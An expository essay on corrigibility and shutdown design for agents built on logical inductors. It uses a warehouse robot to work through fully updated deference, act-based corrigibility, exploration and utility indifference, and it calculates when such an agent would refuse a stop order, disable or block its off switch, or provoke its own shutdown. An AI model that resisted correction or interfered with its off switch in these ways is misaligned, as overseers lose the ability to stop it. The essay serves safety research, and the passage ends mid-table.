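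Trust also limits how far a person's opinion can differ from what they think it should be. If you should be at least 90 percent confident that you should be at least 90 percent confident of a claim, you should be at least 81 percent confident of that claim (0.9 × 0.9). The same arithmetic applies to Self-Trust, so an agent that is 90 percent sure it will later give M_n a probability clearly above 0.9 must already give it a probability of about 0.81 or more.

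Self-Trust has almost the same form as Trust, which is a requirement on rational opinion that holds exactly and on every occasion. But Self-Trust is a theorem about a particular class of reasoners, and it holds only approximately, with an error that approaches zero over time.

Trust also uses a sharp threshold, whereas Self-Trust needs a ramp. One of Dorst's puzzles shows why. You glimpse an unmarked clock whose hand has twelve possible positions, and your glimpse leaves the true position and its two neighbours equally likely. If the hand is at 3, you can't tell whether it is at 2, 3 or 4, so you think an odd position is one-third likely. If it is at 2, you think an odd position is two-thirds likely. "The position is odd" is therefore true exactly when your evidence makes it less than 50 percent likely. Dorst concludes that this must be a bad description of the evidence, and Trust rules it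 out. A logical inductor can't exclude such cases, because it must also assign probabilities to self-defeating sentences like those in the earlier drills.

With graded conditions, a logical inductor satisfies more than Trust requires. In the conditional form of No Expected Net Update, we can choose a weight that selects later probabilities between, say, 0.70 and 0.72 and falls gradually to zero at the edges. The theorem implies that the agent's present probability, conditional on its later probability being in that range, is also in that range, up to a vanishing error. This is a graded version of Reflection. It doesn't conflict with Dorst's argument, because that argument concerns people who are unsure what their evidence supports, while a logical inductor's uncertainty about its own present probabilities shrinks to zero by the Introspection theorem.

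### What trust is worth in a decision

Dorst proves that in his models you obey Trust exactly when, for every choice you might face, you expect to do at least as well by choosing the option the better-informed evidence favors as by fixing your choice in advance.

This gives an agent a reason not to bind itself to obey. Return to the agent that puts M_5 at 0.30, and suppose that by its goals a wrong decision costs 10 units, whether it obeys when it should refuse or refuses when it should obey. If it commits itself on day 5 to obeying, its expected loss is 0.30 × 10 = 3 units. If it leaves the decision until day 50, it will refuse at 0.96 and obey at 0.08. Its expected loss is then

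0.25 × 0.04 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.08 × 10 = 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 units

On day 5 the agent would therefore give up as much as 2.3 units to avoid the commitment. The calculation uses all three kinds of trust, because it assumes the later agent will have the same goals and will act on its beliefs. For a logical inductor, the conditional form of No Expected Net Update supports the same preference if the decision varies continuously with the later probability.

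### An overseer who is right nine times in ten

An agent can trust other people's judgement in addition to its own. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 percent sure of something, but you may still do better by letting her decide for you than by deciding yourself. An agent could likewise let an imperfect overseer decide whether it should stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues formally that a robot has an incentive to let a somewhat rational human switch it off if it is uncertain what the human wants. This argument no longer applies once the robot is certain.

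Suppose the overseer watches the warehouse on a camera and orders a stop whenever someone seems to be in the aisle. Of the last 1,000 orders, 900 were right, and the other 100 wasted time because the aisle was empty. The agent wants to avoid both collisions and wasted stops, so M_n is true when the aisle is empty. The agent has no sensors of its own, so it treats an order as evidence that someone is there, gives M_n a probability of 0.10, and obeys.

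The agent then gains access to the camera. It can now see what the overseer sees and predict the order, so hearing the order gives it no new information. The agent also gains a floor sensor, which always recognises an empty aisle but misses one person in 200. In 1,000 orders like the earlier ones, the sensor would correctly report an empty aisle 100 times and miss a person 4.5 times on average. When it reports an empty aisle, the probability of M_n is therefore 100/104.5, or about 0.957. The overseer's record is still 90 percent, but the sensor's report is stronger evidence.

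A sensible agent would still obey at this point, because hitting someone is far worse than a wasted stop. If it is 1,000 times worse, refusing is worthwhile only when the probability of M_n exceeds 1000/1001, or about 0.9990. But another floor sensor, just as accurate and with independent errors, reduces the number of missed people from 4.5 to 0.0225. When both sensors report an empty aisle, the probability of M_n is about 0.9998, which is above the threshold, so the agent refuses despite the high stakes.

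The agent can foresee all this before anyone installs the sensors. On day 5 it puts M_5 at 0.10 and would obey an order given that day. If it knows that both sensors will be working by day 50, it assigns a probability of about 0.10 to refusing an order then. By Self-Trust, it already agrees with the refusal it would make.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the general difficulty. Some designers hope to make an AI accept shutdown by leaving it uncertain about its own goals and telling it that humans know more about them. In Arbital's example, the AI thinks one of three utility functions is correct and that humans know which. It is pursuing the first when its programmers move towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely.

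Suppose the AI's best compromise between the two remaining functions would score 40 on whichever is correct, while the humans would score 60 if it shut down and let them act. The AI then prefers to shut down because the humans know which function is correct, even if it is much better than they are at pursuing a known goal. But it could also use their knowledge by avoiding shutdown, working out the correct function from watching them, and then pursuing that function itself. If this would score 90, the AI prefers it to shutting down.

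Designers could try to block this by making the AI believe that human behaviour won't reveal the correct function. But then the AI also has no reason to expect the humans' actions to score well under that function. If no observation can reveal the correct function, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though it had a single fixed goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result, that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

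Arbital also argues that an AI can resist human interference now because it expects to learn. If it can predict that it will eventually want to act without that interference, it should behave as if it had already reached that point. For a logical inductor, the self-trust theorems supply the part of this argument about beliefs. The rest depends on the agent keeping its goals and acting on them.

None of this is harmful if the agent's goals are right. In the warehouse, refusing when both sensors report an empty aisle avoids almost all the wasted stops at a tiny risk, and an overseer who saw the readings would probably withdraw the order. But refusing can be harmful when the goals leave something out. Suppose the overseer orders a stop because exhaust fumes are making the staff ill. The aisle is empty, M_n is true by the agent's goals, and the agent confidently refuses. More evidence about the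 aisle won't correct it, because its goals don't cover fumes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) caricatures this problem by describing an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

According to Arbital, the problem would disappear if designers could specify an initial uncertainty that reliably led the AI to the designers' true values. But then they could let the AI improve itself freely and would hardly need it to be corrigible. As of 2017, Arbital reported that no formal proposal of this kind was known to have survived scrutiny.

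Instead, Arbital looks for an AI that believes its own reasoning about its goals will reach the wrong answer, however much evidence it takes in. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, you will die in the city you choose. Self-Trust suggests it would be hard to give a logical inductor such a belief. The inductor can expect to be wrong in cases like the self-defeating drills, where its forecast affects the outcome. But whether an aisle is empty doesn't depend on what the agent thinks, so it can't keep expecting its later conclusions about the aisle to be wrong.

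### An agent that wants to remain correctable

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), a post with the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues, proposes a way around this problem. Its "act-based" agent tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent remain correctable. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, not because the press is evidence about some further goal.

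In the warehouse, this changes what M_n means. Obeying is now a mistake only if the overseer would prefer the agent to ignore the order, and the floor sensors provide little evidence about that. Even when the agent is 99.98 percent sure that the aisle is empty, it can predict that the overseer wants a machine that stops when told to, and perhaps also reports the empty aisle. Learning what the overseer knows doesn't make the order irrelevant, because giving the order changes what the overseer wants the agent to do.

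Self-Trust then helps the overseer. If M_n, in this new sense, is false in every episode and the background theory can prove it, Provability Induction implies that the agent's probability for M_n tends to zero. The agent expects to go on thinking that it should obey, and it trusts that later opinion. But it also obeys the 100 mistaken orders in every thousand, unless the overseer withdraws them after hearing its report.

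Much depends on how accurately the agent must understand its overseer. Christiano argues that it doesn't need a very good model of human preferences to predict that people want their robot to turn off when they press the button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. An agent considering an action precisely because it would manipulate the overseer shouldn't find it hard to predict that the overseer would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, has replied that such predictions only seem easy to humans. Christiano answers that recognising whether a given plan misleads someone is objectively easier than devising a deceptive plan. A more capable agent should also make fewer mistakes of this kind.

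Christiano contrasts an act-based agent with one that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer. A slight difference in values is enough to make the second agent and its overseer adversaries. An act-based agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", in which an imperfect agent tends to correct its own errors and to build successors more corrigible than itself.

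The institute's researchers doubt that training can put an agent in this basin. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they argue that an AI trained to be corrigible is likely to learn brittle substitutes for corrigibility that look right during training but lead it badly astray once it becomes more powerful. Christiano's argument doesn't resolve this worry, because it mostly concerns situations like those the agent met in training, and he sets aside whether the agent's predictions remain reliable elsewhere. He suggests adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the agent fail, but grants that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures.

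A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs can't settle this dispute. An act-based agent in the warehouse may correctly predict on day 5 that the overseer will want it to stop on day 50, but not know whether it will care what the overseer wants by then.

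## An agent choosing whether to disable its off switch

A logical inductor can forecast whether an agent will stop, but something else has to choose what the agent does. The simplest agent built on an inductor estimates how well each available action would turn out and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the warehouse agent can reach the cable to its own off switch, and in each episode it either disables the switch or leaves it alone. Let A_n be the sentence "the agent disables its off switch in episode n", and let U_n be its utility in that episode, a number between 0 and 1. To keep the dates simple, episode n takes place on day n. The agent computes

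E_n(U_n | A_n) and E_n(U_n | not A_n)

and disables the switch if disabling has the higher estimate.

Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability of φ given ψ in the usual way, as P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), but cap it at 1. The cap is necessary because an inductor may take a while to learn that "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ. In their example, on day 17 the inductor gives "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12 and ψ only 0.01, so the uncapped conditional probability would be 12. To get a conditional expected value, we use conditional probabilities in the earlier formula for E_n.

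### Dividing by a small probability

Suppose U_n is 1 if the day's deliveries all arrive and 0 if they don't. The agent has left the switch alone for a long time and now gives disabling it a probability of 0.001. If it did disable the switch, the deliveries would arrive only 20 percent of the time, because the overseer would usually notice and halt the work. The joint probability of "the agent disables the switch and the deliveries arrive" should therefore be 0.0002. If the inductor's price for that sentence is too high by 0.0005, the agent's estimate for disabling the switch is

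0.0007 / 0.001 = 0.7

instead of 0.2. An error of a twentieth of a cent has moved the estimate by 0.5. If the agent correctly estimates that leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6, it now disables the switch. The same error in the joint probability for leaving the switch alone would hardly matter, because 0.0005/0.999 is still about 0.0005.

The logical induction criterion doesn't rule out such mistakes. The errors in the joint probabilities tend to zero, but the probability of disabling the switch may tend to zero just as fast, and then the criterion puts no limit on the error in the conditional probability, which is the ratio of the two. This is likely to happen because the agent's choice depends on its own prices, and by the Introspection theorem it comes to know those prices almost exactly. If leaving the switch alone looks clearly better, the agent becomes nearly certain that it will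 do so.

An agent that overestimates an action's reward will take the action, get less than it expected, and correct its estimate. But if it underestimates the reward, it avoids the action and never sees the evidence that would correct the estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that for some logical inductors, an agent that can take either 5 or 10 units of reward ends up always taking the 5.

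In the inductor that Garrabrant describes, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It makes conditional bets, which become void if their condition is false. It correctly bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and wrongly bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the 10. The agent therefore takes the 5, which voids the wrong bets, and the trader still has its money for the next round. No other trader has enough money to change the estimate.

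If leaving the off switch alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.5, an agent with a similar trader in its market would still disable the switch in every episode. Its forecasts of its own behaviour and of the utility it actually receives would be accurate throughout.

### Conditions that almost never hold

Self-Trust doesn't solve this problem, because it also becomes a weak constraint when its condition is very unlikely. Let φ_n be the sentence "the agent disables its switch in episode n and nobody gets hurt". Suppose that on day n the agent assigns a probability of only 0.001 to later being clearly more than 95 percent sure of φ_n. Self-Trust then requires it to assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 to having that later belief and φ_n being true.

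If the agent gave the combination a probability of zero, it would miss this target by less than a tenth of a cent. But it would be certain that if it ever came to believe it had disabled the switch safely, it would be wrong. The agent can remain certain of this forever without violating the theorem if the probability that it comes to hold that belief tends to zero, as with the increasingly rare objections to the stop order.

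Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about conditional beliefs called Closure Under Conditioning. If we condition all of a logical inductor's probabilities on a fixed sentence ψ, the result is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. The results about learning and self-trust therefore apply to what the agent believes under that supposition. The theorem also covers a growing list of suppositions, as long as a fast program can write down the list and the agent conditions on the first n of them on day n. For example, conditioning an inductor that has no axioms on Peano arithmetic gives an inductor for Peano arithmetic.

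However, an agent choosing an action on day n needs to suppose that it disables the switch in episode n, and the next day it replaces that supposition with one about episode n+1. The theorem's growing list would instead require it to suppose that it has disabled the switch in every episode so far.

If the agent left the switch alone in episode 1, A_1 contradicts the record of what it did. Once the deductive process lists that record, no plausible world is compatible with A_1. A trader can exploit a market only through gains in plausible worlds, so any later prices would satisfy the criterion. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing useful.

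Counterpossible questions are about what would follow from something impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine asking a mathematician in 1993 what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false. The mathematician could have given an informative answer about elliptic curves. After the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic allowed any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive reasons to expect sensible answers from a logical inductor, at least before the proof arrives, but acknowledge that they have no guarantee.

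They also cite an argument by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein that counterpossible questions are central to designing robust decision-making algorithms. An agent that runs a deterministic program can take only one action in a given situation, so when it compares its options, it has to consider logically impossible scenarios, even though it may not yet know which scenarios are impossible.

### Disabling the switch to learn what happens

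The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action whatever its estimates, so that it can learn from the results. Garrabrant describes a version that uses the agent's own forecasts in place of a coin toss. For the off switch, with a small exploration rate ε, the rule is:

- if P_n(A_n) is below ε, disable the switch;
- if P_n(not A_n) is below ε, leave the switch alone;
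- otherwise, take the action with the higher estimate.

This case works like the self-defeating drills. When leaving the switch alone has the higher estimate, the agent disables the switch exactly when it assigns disabling a probability below ε. Its forecast settles near ε, and it disables the switch in about a fraction ε of episodes, in the same limit-point sense as before.

With ε = 0.01, an error of 0.0005 in the joint probability moves the estimate for disabling by about 0.05 instead of 0.5. The error in the estimate now tends to zero as the errors in the joint probabilities do. The rich trader from Garrabrant's example also starts to lose money, because the agent sometimes takes the action the trader is betting against.

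But an agent that explores when it has an off switch will sometimes disable the switch. At a rate of 1 percent, it does so about 10 times in 1,000 episodes. If these choices behave like independent events, the chance that it never does so in that time is about 1 in 23,000.

Ten trials also don't teach the agent much. If the deliveries arrive about half the time when the switch is disabled, the agent's estimate of that rate from ten trials has a standard error of about 0.16. A lower exploration rate makes disabling rarer but slows learning. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the agent would need about 100,000 episodes to collect ten trials. At any fixed rate, it keeps disabling the switch even after it has learned that this is a bad idea.

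### Exploring less and less often

The agent could instead explore less often as it learns. The post *density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, looks for an exploration rate that tends to zero, so that the agent eventually loses almost nothing by exploring. The rate must also stay high enough that a trader who keeps betting against a good action eventually runs out of money.

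An exploration rate of 2^(−n) in episode n falls too quickly. The expected total number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a rich enough trader can survive that. With a rate of 1/n, the expected number grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 episodes and 14.4 after a million.

Even this isn't enough, because the trader can choose when to interfere. It could make leaving the switch alone look worthless only in episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of explorations in those episodes is again 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the trader risks only a limited loss. This is a serious problem if those episodes are especially important.

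If the agent explores according to its own forecasts, a second trader can prevent all exploration in those episodes. With an exploration rate of 1/n, the agent leaves the switch alone as an experiment only if it gives that action a probability below 1/n. The second trader buys shares in "the agent leaves the switch alone" to keep their price just above 1/n. The agent then disables its off switch in every one of these episodes, and the shares turn out to be worthless. If the trader needs one share each time, it pays a little over 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, or about a dollar in total. Neither trader runs out of money.

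The same trick works against any exploration rate that tends to zero and can be computed by a fast program. The traders only have to pick episodes far enough apart that the exploration rates in those episodes have a finite sum.

*Density zero exploration* avoids this problem by making the agent explore infinitely often in every infinite set of episodes that a fast program can pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. In the kth episode of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The overall exploration rate still tends to zero, but the expected number of explorations within each set is infinite.

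A later post, *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, describes a problem that arises when the agent learns only after a long delay whether it has explored. The obvious proof that exploration never stops relies on a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores" whenever exploration is too rare. If the results arrive slowly, this trader's possible debts can grow without limit. An update to the post resolves this by assuming that the results arrive quickly enough in some infinite selection of episodes.

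Exploration remains unsafe for an off switch because the agent still disables the switch infinitely often. *Density zero exploration* acknowledges that the method is inadequate for actions with lasting consequences. An agent must never take an action that would destroy everything of value, which conflicts with the requirement to keep exploring. Disabling an off switch could have such consequences if the overseer needed to stop the agent in that episode.

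### Experiments that teach the wrong lesson

Exploration can also teach an agent to disable its switch even when doing so makes it worse off. Garrabrant shows this by changing the example with 5 and 10 units so that the agent earns a large bonus if it forecasts that it will take the 5. Because the bonus depends on this forecast, whoever gives the bonus knows no more than the agent about when the agent will explore.

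In the warehouse, suppose disabling the switch is worth 10 units, because the agent avoids interruptions, and leaving it alone is worth 5. The overseer also gives the agent extra work worth up to 100 units, in proportion to the agent's forecast that it will leave the switch alone. With an exploration rate of 1 percent, the agent earns:

| Agent's usual behaviour | Forecast of leaving the switch alone | Earnings if it leaves the switch alone | Earnings if it disables the switch |
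|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.99 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Disables the switch | 0.01 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The agent finds that it earns 5 units more when it disables the switch, whatever its usual behaviour, so it learns to disable it almost every time. The overseer then stops giving it extra work, and the agent's usual earnings fall to 11 units, when they could have been 104.

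The agent's estimates are accurate for an unexpected change of behaviour in a single episode, but they don't cover how much it would earn by reliably leaving the switch alone. *Predictable Exploration* describes this as the main problem with random exploration, where an agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Making the experiments predictable doesn't completely solve the problem, because if the agent can foresee its action, it is again conditioning on something it knows to be false when it considers the alternative.

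### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski (2017) proposes a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy, a program that turns later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor up to day n and follows the policy. This imitates updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before learning certain facts.

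The agent still explores, but by trying out policies. It can't predict these experiments from its early beliefs, so it can learn from them. But anyone who has run the inductor for longer can predict them, so the agent also learns how others respond to each policy. In the warehouse, the overseer can work out which policy the agent has chosen and assign the extra work accordingly. Always leaving the switch alone then earns 5 + 100 = 105 units, while always disabling it earns 10, so the agent learns to leave it alone.

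Demski says this method also leads the agent to take the 10 in Garrabrant's original example, but calls it "just a dirty trick" because it depends on carefully choosing how long to run the inductor before choosing a policy. If this period is too short, the agent's beliefs are still chaotic, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the facts it was supposed to ignore.

The method also makes learning slower. If the agent chooses its policy for day n using its beliefs from day √n, its choice on day 1,000,000 depends on its beliefs from day 1,000. If it uses the base-2 logarithm of n instead of the square root, that choice depends on its beliefs from about day 20.

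Policy selection also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but otherwise lets the agent cross safely. Demski sketches an argument that the agent eventually refuses to cross except as an experiment, even if it starts with the right beliefs. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It will then cross only as an experiment, so crossing really will lead to an explosion. The agent can follow this reasoning, which shows that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stops crossing except as an experiment.

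Something similar could happen with an off switch that needs regular maintenance. Suppose the agent has to disconnect the switch briefly to service it. The overseer approves of this, but will scrap the machine if the agent ever disconnects the switch as an experiment. If Demski's argument is correct, the agent would stop maintaining its off switch.

Even where policy selection works, the agent sometimes tries a policy of disabling the switch. Because this exploration isn't truly random, an overseer with enough computing power could predict when it will happen and take precautions. But the overseer would need those precautions for as long as the agent kept exploring.

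### Learning without experiments

The post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* presents a more general result about the danger of exploration, from a paper its author wrote with Marcus Hutter. In an environment that is at least slightly difficult and dangerous, an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit also explores enough to get itself killed. The post recommends that a person or another trusted entity do all of an agent's exploring for it.

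In the warehouse, the overseer could disconnect the switch under controlled conditions while the agent watched. This would be much safer, but "the overseer disconnects the switch" is a different sentence from A_n. The deliveries might arrive on time when the overseer disconnects the switch, but not when the agent does so without permission. None of the theorems guarantees that a logical inductor will correctly apply what it learns from one case to the other.

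The designer could also avoid conditional probabilities by writing a separate computation for each action, as we did earlier for M_n. The agent can estimate the result of each computation without assuming anything false about its own behaviour, so it doesn't have to divide by a tiny probability.

It is difficult to decide what else should change along with the action. Demski points out that someone outside a decision problem can substitute one action for another and see what happens, but an agent inside the problem can't do this from the outside. In the example with extra work, suppose the designer changes the agent's action but leaves the overseer's forecast at 0.99. The agent will calculate that disabling the switch earns 109 units and leaving it alone earns 104, and it will make the same mistake as before. If the designer also changes the forecast to match the action, the agent will choose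 correctly. But to do this, the designer has to know how the overseer's expectations depend on the agent's program, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

A designer who already knows that the agent should never disable its switch can remove that option. The agent then does not need to estimate E_n(U_n | A_n), and an error in that estimate does no harm unless another part of the design relies on it.

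## Shutdown designs that rely on the agent's own estimates

Removing an option protects the off switch only against the kinds of interference the designer has thought of. A more general approach is to remove the agent's reason to interfere. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator. The threat alone wouldn't make the AI behave, because the AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong considered making it indifferent to the detonation. Designs of this kind usually depend on numbers the agent has to estimate, and a small error in them can restore the reason to interfere.

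### Compensation for stopping

Soares and colleagues study a version of Armstrong's idea for an agent that acts, learns whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. The designer supplies one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The agent maximises a combined function U:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N;
- if someone presses it, U = U_S + f(a).

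Here a is the agent's first action and f(a) is a compensation term:

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

The first part gives the agent the value it would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts what it already expects to get from U_S. Adding f(a) to U_S therefore gives the agent the same expected value whether or not someone presses the button. The compensation doesn't depend on the agent's final action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any expected utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

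Suppose that continuing is worth 100 units and stopping is worth 0, so the correct compensation is 100. The overseer is equally likely to press the button or not, and the agent can block the button but loses 0.5 units by doing so. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. If it blocks the button, it expects 99.5, so it leaves the button alone.

Now suppose the designer sets the compensation at 98. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 98 = 99, while blocking it is still worth 99.5, so a 2 percent error in the compensation leads the agent to block the button.

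In general, the agent blocks the button if the shortfall in compensation, multiplied by the probability of a press, exceeds what the agent would lose by blocking. With these figures, any compensation below 99 is too low. If the agent would lose only 0.01 by blocking, the compensation would have to be at least 99.98. Soares and colleagues note that the less the agent loses by manipulation, the more precise the compensation must be. This is a problem for a design meant for capable agents, which may find ways to interfere that lose them very little.

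Too much compensation is also dangerous. If it is set at 102, leaving the button alone is worth 101, but guaranteeing a press is worth 101.5, even after subtracting 0.5 for provoking it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it.

### Compensation from a logical inductor

The proofs use exact expected values. Soares and colleagues don't consider logical inductors, so any claim about what happens when an inductor supplies the values is an inference.

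Suppose that on day 5 the warehouse agent estimates that continuing is worth 98, and sets its compensation for the order due on day 50 at 98. By day 40 it has worked out that continuing is worth 100, but the compensation is still 98, so the agent blocks the button. The theorem on Expected Future Expectations implies that the agent can't keep foreseeing a rise like this, but its estimates can still change in ways that average out.

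For example, the agent may think on day 5 that its day-40 estimate is equally likely to be 100 or 96, which averages 98. If the estimate rises to 100, the agent blocks the button. If it falls to 96, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 98 = 97, while provoking a press is worth 98 − 0.5 = 97.5, since doing so loses 0.5. The agent interferes in both cases, even though the compensation of 98 was right on average.

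Soares and colleagues recognise that indifference has to survive changes in the agent's prospects, such as winning a lottery, and that a longer-lived agent needs new correction terms after each action and observation. If the agent recalculates the compensation at each choice, some errors become harmless. Suppose it wrongly estimates that continuing is worth 90 and also uses that figure to calculate the compensation. Leaving the button alone then appears to be worth 90 and blocking it 89.5, so the error cancels out.

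A logical inductor doesn't guarantee this cancellation. If the designer asks for the expected value of U directly, the inductor prices U separately from the quantities that make it up, and on a given day these prices may be inconsistent. The designer has to make sure the agent calculates the value of continuing once and uses the same number in both places.

Even then, the agent can still make errors in comparing the two actions. Its estimates for leaving the button alone and for blocking it are conditional on different actions, at least one of which it won't take, and they may be wrong by different amounts. A relative error of more than 0.5 is enough to make the agent block the button.

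This error can be largest when the overseer most wants to stop the agent. Suppose the overseer is 99 percent likely to press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The compensation depends on what continuing would be worth in the other 1 percent of cases. To find this, the agent estimates the expected value of "utility from continuing, counted only if nobody presses" and divides it by 0.01. The correct expected value is 1 unit, which gives 100, but if the inductor estimates 0.98, the result is 98. Blocking the button makes "nobody presses" almost certain, so the agent can estimate the value of blocking much more accurately, at 99.5. Because 99.5 is higher than 98, the agent blocks the button.

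These errors tend to zero if the conditions don't become too rare, but the shutdown design fails if the agent destroys its button even once before the errors are small enough.

### Faults that exact estimates don't remove

Exact compensation also rewards the agent for losing its ability to stop. Suppose the agent can save 0.1 units of work by leaving the stop function out of a new vehicle's software, and that U_S would penalise this by 1,000 units if someone pressed the button. The compensation then rises by 1,000.1, which cancels the penalty and adds the saving, so the agent gains 0.1 units whether or not anyone presses the button. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids this fault but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

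The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values each action by what it expects if the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm appears to be worth 10. An agent like this might arrange to be shut down after every outcome except the best one.

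Causal indifference, a later design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids both faults. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it as scoring each plan in two imagined cases: one where an outside intervention makes the stop order arrive, and one where an outside intervention prevents it. The agent adds the two scores with fixed weights. It cannot change those weights, so it needs no compensation term and has a reason to prepare for both cases. Building the arm no longer helps, because the coin can still land tails in the imagined case without an order. However, the agent has no incentive to keep the overseer properly informed, and it can still make mistakes when comparing plans' scores.

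### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and other authorised changes without becoming worse at its task. The method first lets the agent ignore stop orders without penalty. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to obey a stop order if one arrives. Because it can simply ignore the order, it has no reason to spend resources on disabling the off switch.

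The method then replaces the agent's reward for each action with the value the agent predicts that action would have under the original goal if it ignored all orders. The agent receives this reward immediately, even if it chooses to obey, and gets a small bonus for obeying. It cares only about the immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future.

With our earlier figures, an even chance of an order and a bonus of 1, the values are:

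| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, ignore orders | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the switch alone, obey orders | 50 | 101 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore orders | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Unplug the switch, obey orders | 99.5 | 100.5 |

The original agent leaves the switch alone but ignores orders. The transformed agent also leaves the switch alone, and obeys.

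Hudson's main theorem assumes that the agent knows the exact values, that its original goal places no value on preventing changes for its own sake, and that its surroundings don't respond to which goal it has. But Hudson points out that the incentive to obey survives any error in the estimates, provided that the agent uses the same estimate for obeying and for ignoring orders. If it wrongly values leaving the switch alone at 60 instead of 100, it values ignoring orders at 60 and obeying at 61. If a logical inductor estimated the value separately for each case, the bonus of 1 would guarantee the incentive to obey only when the errors in the two estimates differed by less than 1.

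The choice between leaving the switch alone and unplugging it is less robust. If the agent values leaving the switch alone at 99 and still values unplugging it at 99.5, the bonus raises these to 100 and 100.5, so the agent unplugs it. The design tolerates errors in this comparison only up to the value the agent loses by unplugging the switch. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so loses it no value, so designers must make sure that interference does lose it value.

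The estimates are also hard to learn, because they describe what would happen if the agent ignored orders, which the transformed agent no longer does. It can still learn from episodes in which no order arrives, since obeying and ignoring orders then lead to the same result. Hudson also suggests improving the estimates by having the agent actually ignore an order with some small probability, though this means it would occasionally disobey.

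In one of Hudson's experiments, small neural-network agents learned to cross a grid on which an authorised shutdown tile sent a stop signal 90 percent of the time. The agents could ignore the signal or take a detour to disable the tile. In two test layouts, agents with the transformed reward accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile sent a signal. Ordinary agents did so in less than 10 percent of runs. Agents that couldn't ignore the signal disabled the tile in 63 and 80 percent of runs. The transformation can therefore work with learned estimates, at least in a very small world.

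### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer one 50-day trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any 50-day trajectory and any 100-day one.

Thornley's agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, and no improvement to either run gives it one. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would prefer whichever option was slightly improved. Thornley's design doesn't require two values to be equal, so a shortfall of 2 units doesn't matter in the way it does for a utility-indifferent agent.

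In practice, each action leads to several possible lengths with different probabilities. Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind will compare its options separately for each length. It won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Suppose the warehouse agent will stop on either day 50 or day 100 and earns one unit a day. Blocking the switch costs 0.5 units and raises its chance of reaching day 100 from 1 percent to 99 percent:

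| Action | Value if it stops on day 50 | Value if it stops on day 100 | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Block the switch | 49.5 | 99.5 | 99 |

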